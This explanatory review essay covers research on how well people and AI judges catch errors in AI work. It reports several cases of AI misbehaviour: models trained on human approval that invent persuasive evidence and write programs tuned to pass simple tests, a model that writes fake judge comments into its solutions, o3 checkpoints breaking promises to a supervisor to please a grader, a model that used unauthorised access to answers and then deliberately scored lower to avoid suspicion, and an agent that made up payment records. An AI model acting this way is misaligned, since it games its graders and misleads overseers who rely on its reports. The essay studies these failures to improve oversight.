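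These reviewers were probably more careful than most. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in practice, for example by agreeing with every argument or submitting verdicts that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Correct verdicts also paid more, $3 instead of $1.50 for reading and up to $9 for a program. No reviewer saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from before or after training. Reviewers rated their confidence that the answer was right at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

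Their verdicts did not train the models. Wen and colleagues used three substitutes:

- **Reading, general reward:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies to their own questions.
- **Reading, task-specific reward:** a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. These people had no time limit.
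- **Programming:** full reward for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, reviewers had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

The programming rule's verdicts correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

### What changed after training

Wen and colleagues reported how often the model was correct, how often reviewers approved, how often reviewers were wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong answer. They calculated this last measure, the false positive rate, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could have changed just because the model was failing on different questions.

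| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve much in any of the three settings, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 percentage points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites that drop as evidence that this kind of training produces an illusion of progress.

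Even before the task-specific training, the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reading 5,000 tokens properly takes about 15 minutes, so in three minutes they could only skim the passage and had to rely on the model's argument. After the training, they were wrong more than half the time.

Between 71% and 76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the trained model's work, so a few gullible reviewers can't explain the results. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Reviewers also didn't try less hard on the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

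To check that the reward was to blame, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. This time the models got better at the tasks, and the false positive rate rose far less. Readers often answered that they were unsure, because the training hadn't made the arguments more persuasive. The programmers became more confident, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. So whether reinforcement learning makes mistakes harder to see depends on what the reward measures.

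### What the convincing mistakes looked like

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and an argument could start by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After training, the model stuck to its answer and supported it with plausible statistics or with selectively chosen lines that a reviewer could find in the passage. Its errors about cause and effect also became subtler.

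Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a reviewer tried. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, although the model had never seen them. One program passed four tests and the reviewer was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more branching and fewer separate, named functions. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, and the training had prepared the programs to pass simple ones. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

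Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had identified flawed code almost perfectly, but that code came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' programs.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two choices and the argument itself, so they could reward it for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

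The model in training did not get the whole passage either, because the code cut each one to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what was left. When the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it, the model has little to learn except how to persuade. When the researchers reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

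They then repeated the training with the general reward and the full passage for both models. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original model failed to improve because it lacked the passage. It is weaker evidence about why accuracy fell while reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute this entirely to the missing information, but they also ran the newer model and prompts with the passages still missing or cut. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy was already gone. They reply that the original result is fragile whichever change removed it, which seems fair.

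They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's mistakes are. Its higher accuracy doesn't settle this, because the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept. If its 28 wrong answers in every 100 were as persuasive as the original trained model's, reviewers would accept about 20 of them. Before training, with 51 wrong answers and a false positive rate of 47%, they would have accepted about 24. The total would therefore be lower, even though each wrong answer would be more likely to be accepted.

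Wen and colleagues told their critics that the flaws were part of the design, since real reviewers don't have time to check a long text either. The behaviour of their own readers partly supports this. But the paper doesn't mention the missing passages, and it presents the training as standard practice. The earlier experiments that also withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reading results are best treated as another case of training on a judge who can't see what matters, like the user with the silent installation log.

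The programming results hold up better, though the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment with these flaws corrected. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

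### Newer models with an AI judge

Developers now often replace the human judge with a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the full problem and written solution, so the objection about missing passages doesn't apply. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Only the researchers knew the correct answers.

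The model's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The model learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also added comments written as if they came from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

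Human reviewers would presumably notice some of these tricks, such as a solution that contains its own favourable verdict, but skipped steps and a confident tone might still fool them. When the judge compared two solutions, as raters do with clips, the model learned to exploit it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues got better results by adding a critic, played by the same model, which earned more when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while training on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length, and against a deliberately weakened judge it made up quotations from the solution. The researchers think that, without such limits, debate training will by default produce players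 that exploit the judge.

### Siding with the grader

The models in these experiments could learn to please a judge without representing one. More capable models sometimes reason explicitly about the grader, meaning whatever process scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for an odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model disregarded the user's request and gave an even number.

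Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency. Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may recognise the test and respond as it predicts the testers would like. They therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model's only goal is to do what its developers want, it should follow the leadership in both cases.

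They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
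| Late | 87% | 9% |

One copy of the late version read documents saying that the grader wanted the task finished, and it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The other copy read that the grader wanted honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite, and it mostly kept its promise. The gap between how often the two copies broke the promise grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

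The same thing happened with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented EU law. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But the method also gave sensible results on models whose habits were known. After another group's training led the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, which had picked up the habit less strongly, the shift rose from 2 to 15. *Physics of RL*, which describes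 a toy model of training, suggests that more varied tasks make such behaviour more likely, because pleasing the grader is rewarded in all of them.

The study doesn't measure whether people accept more wrong work from the later versions, and there seems to be no repeat of the 2024 human study with models this capable. But a model that aims for its grader's approval has no reason to avoid mistakes the grader can't see, and it may also avoid doing suspiciously well. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

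## Checking the finished work of coding and computer agents

In 2026, agents often work alone for a long time, writing software or using a computer's browser and files. Few people watch all of this work. Reviewers usually judge the result, perhaps with a summary or a trace, the written log of the agent's steps. Like a clip, each of these shows only part of what happened. But reviewers can also run the program, open the saved file or visit the website the agent used, which a contractor judging 1.7 seconds of the Atari game Q*bert could not do. Whether they catch a mistake then depends on whether they make such checks and what they choose to check.

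### Python tasks with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but were warned that they covered only basic functionality.

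The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the checks fail and a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the visible checks missed. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, or 39%.

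They rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Time spent on the task distinguished successes from failures much better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the error after finding it, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have turned the failures into successes. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking.

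Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The choice of defect mattered even more. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes into one. The 39% is an average over six bugs, and another six could have given a very different figure. The researchers also planted these bugs in short programs, and errors that survive training on human approval may be harder to find. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

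### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks. In 23 of those, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested a risk that came from the task's requirements, and 35 of these attempts produced evidence of the defect. Five times, participants didn't realise what that evidence meant, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

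The refund error shows why a sensible test can miss a bug. A participant might worry about cancelled charges, test one and get the right total. To expose the error, they would have to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. But someone who thinks of that test already suspects refunds, and coming to suspect them is most of the difficulty in finding the error.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then did three more.

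| Number of silent-defect tasks in which participants ... | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| checked further | 33 | 32 |
| tested a relevant risk | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect from it | 11 | 19 |
| resolved the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants checked no more often in the second round, but they recognised and resolved more defects. These increases were statistically significant after allowing for the difficulty of each task, while the increases in relevant tests and in evidence were not. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant said that failing a task had suggested there might be a trap in the questions. That is a good reason to be careful in an experiment, but developers at work rarely find out promptly about bugs they have missed, so the first-round figure of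 28% may be closer to ordinary practice than the second-round figure of 51%.

### After a visible failure

A failed check might make people more careful on the next task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success can undo the effect. That fits their earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one of whom described becoming "mindless" once the system was clearly doing a good job.

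However, the 11 tasks came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The drop is also oddly large. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure wore off, their success rate should have returned to about that level, or four of the 11, but it fell far below it. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but with so few people, some of it is probably luck.

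### What a computer agent's trace shows

An agent that looks something up on the web may leave only an answer and a trace, whereas a coding agent leaves a program that people can run. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check such answers, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots, followed by a final answer.

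In one study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

The errors were small and easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed it. Most of the incomplete lists of appetisers resulted from the agent not scrolling down to the relevant part of the page. A trace lists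 what the agent did, so it has no entry for an omission like this.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. The researchers therefore made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished tasks with them:

- With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly.
- With a short text linked to screenshots, they judged 52% correctly.
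- With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they judged 65% correctly.

Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. It usually was, because the plan was fine and the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one step, a detail that a flowchart leaves out. Video highlights can mislead in a similar way, since every moment they show is real.

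### A faster interface and the same missed errors

For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the matching step and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

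| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The entire gain came from people rejecting two fewer right answers with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. So the new interface may have helped people find errors sooner, but it didn't help them find more, and it made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just exceeds what chance would explain.

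The ticks were probably partly to blame, as the researchers suspect. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, while the error was somewhere else.

### How developers check agents at work

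People in these experiments at least knew that checking was their job. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents in their daily work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents handled smaller tasks.

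Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, agreed a plan with the agent and cut the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it run. Afterwards they reviewed the code, using shortcuts. Many took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything that looked odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

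Not everyone worked like this. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects because colleagues would ask how the code worked. Others let the agent work unchecked on throwaway prototypes, which seems sensible.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents produce more than anyone can review in full. They are surely right about the volume, but two of the shortcuts rely on the same things that misled people in the experiments. Magentic-UI's plans often looked fine when its answers were wrong, and every silent defect in the Python study had passed its checks. One developer's solution was for people to take complete responsibility for the tests, so that nobody would need to look at the code.

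Relying on tests to check an agent's code would move the problem to judging the tests, and people seem to be bad at this as well. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

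These errors can be subtle. In the paper's opening example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers in different positions. If the list contains 2 twice, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion fails. AI-written explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

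*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents should hand over something that suits the task and is easy to check, for example a short note on how a data-processing program treated missing values. This would save time, but a note written by the agent has the same weakness as the green ticks if nobody compares it with what the program does.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

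A reviewer can judge code better from the results of good tests than from the agent's own claims about it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI models as reviewers of other models' code changes. When the reviewers received well-structured but unchecked evidence, they caught more defects but also rejected more good work. When they received the results of the project's official tests, five of the six reviewers got better both at catching defects and at accepting good work, and two judged all 122 held-out cases correctly. Larger models were not consistently better reviewers.

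In ordinary work, a newly requested change has no official tests. Guo and colleagues therefore also used generated tests, and kept those that failed on the old code. Passing a test is no evidence that the agent did the job if the old code already passed it. Human reviewers could apply the same rule, though a test that meets it can still miss the case that matters.

A second reviewer with different blind spots also helps. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real projects. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 80% of the bugs that people had caught before the code went into the main version. It also found 64% of the bugs that came to light only afterwards, which is the more useful figure because human review had missed those bugs. People caught 50% of all the bugs in the benchmark, but that figure results from how the bugs were chosen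 and doesn't measure human skill.

### Annotators with the full record

However, some people who judge agents usually agree with each other. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students in AI judge whether agents had completed long office tasks, which averaged about 60 steps and often involved several applications. For three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the attempts. The two students agreed on 89.2%, 97.7% and 98.6% of these attempts.

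These students worked under much better conditions than a developer with a queue of code to approve. They could see the instruction, the agent's full action history and the screenshots, and they had to cite the steps that supported each label. The published protocol includes no time limit, while the people who judged Magentic-UI's answers had a timer that turned red after five minutes.

They also marked each item on a list of criteria as met or not met, and counted an attempt as complete only if it met them all. Ordinary users often haven't decided what they would accept. One person in the Magentic-UI study saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought this was probably good enough. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a table through a different website from the one the user named.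 Some users would accept that and others wouldn't. Rosset and colleagues also give one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login page it can't pass does well on the first and fails on the second.

The full history matters because errors can stay hidden for many steps. In Hu and colleagues' data, mistakes in perception, planning and when to stop went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were discovered only at the final step. In one attempt, the agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post, and someone who read only the post would have had no reason to doubt them.

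Even a long record may not be enough to judge an agent's work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers of recorded failures could choose "unclear" when the evidence didn't establish the right verdict. This option is much like the "can't tell" button of 2017, except that "unclear" answers stay in the results.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Some of the students' agreement comes from the fact that the agents nearly always failed. The agent with 98.6% agreement completes only about 5% of such tasks. Two people who each passed a random 5% of attempts, without looking at any of them, would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

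$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With observed agreement of 98.6% and chance agreement of 90.5%, kappa is (0.986 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.85, close to the 0.86 that Hu and colleagues report. For the other two agents it was 0.88 and 0.77. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students with video, screenshots and actions agreed 88.4% of the time. Because 53% of those attempts were successes, chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was about 0.77. The two groups were therefore closer in reliability than their raw agreement rates of 88.4% and 98.6% suggest.

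Hu and colleagues also compared people's verdicts with an AI judge's on 245 attempts. The people and the AI judge each passed 29 attempts, giving identical success rates, but only 22 of those attempts were the same. The verdicts agreed in 94% of all cases, yet people rejected about a quarter of the attempts that the AI judge passed.

Even a perfect kappa wouldn't show that the verdicts are right. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct, 20 fail a visible check and 20 have a silent defect. Two reviewers who rely entirely on the check will approve the same 80 and reject the same 20. Their kappa is 1, although they have approved half of the 40 incorrect programs.

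The graduate students were far more careful than that, but Hu and colleagues treat the students' verdicts as the correct answers and have nothing independent to compare them with. Dissanayake and colleagues knew where every defect was, so they could tell that 11 of the 12 scheduling programs people handed in were wrong.
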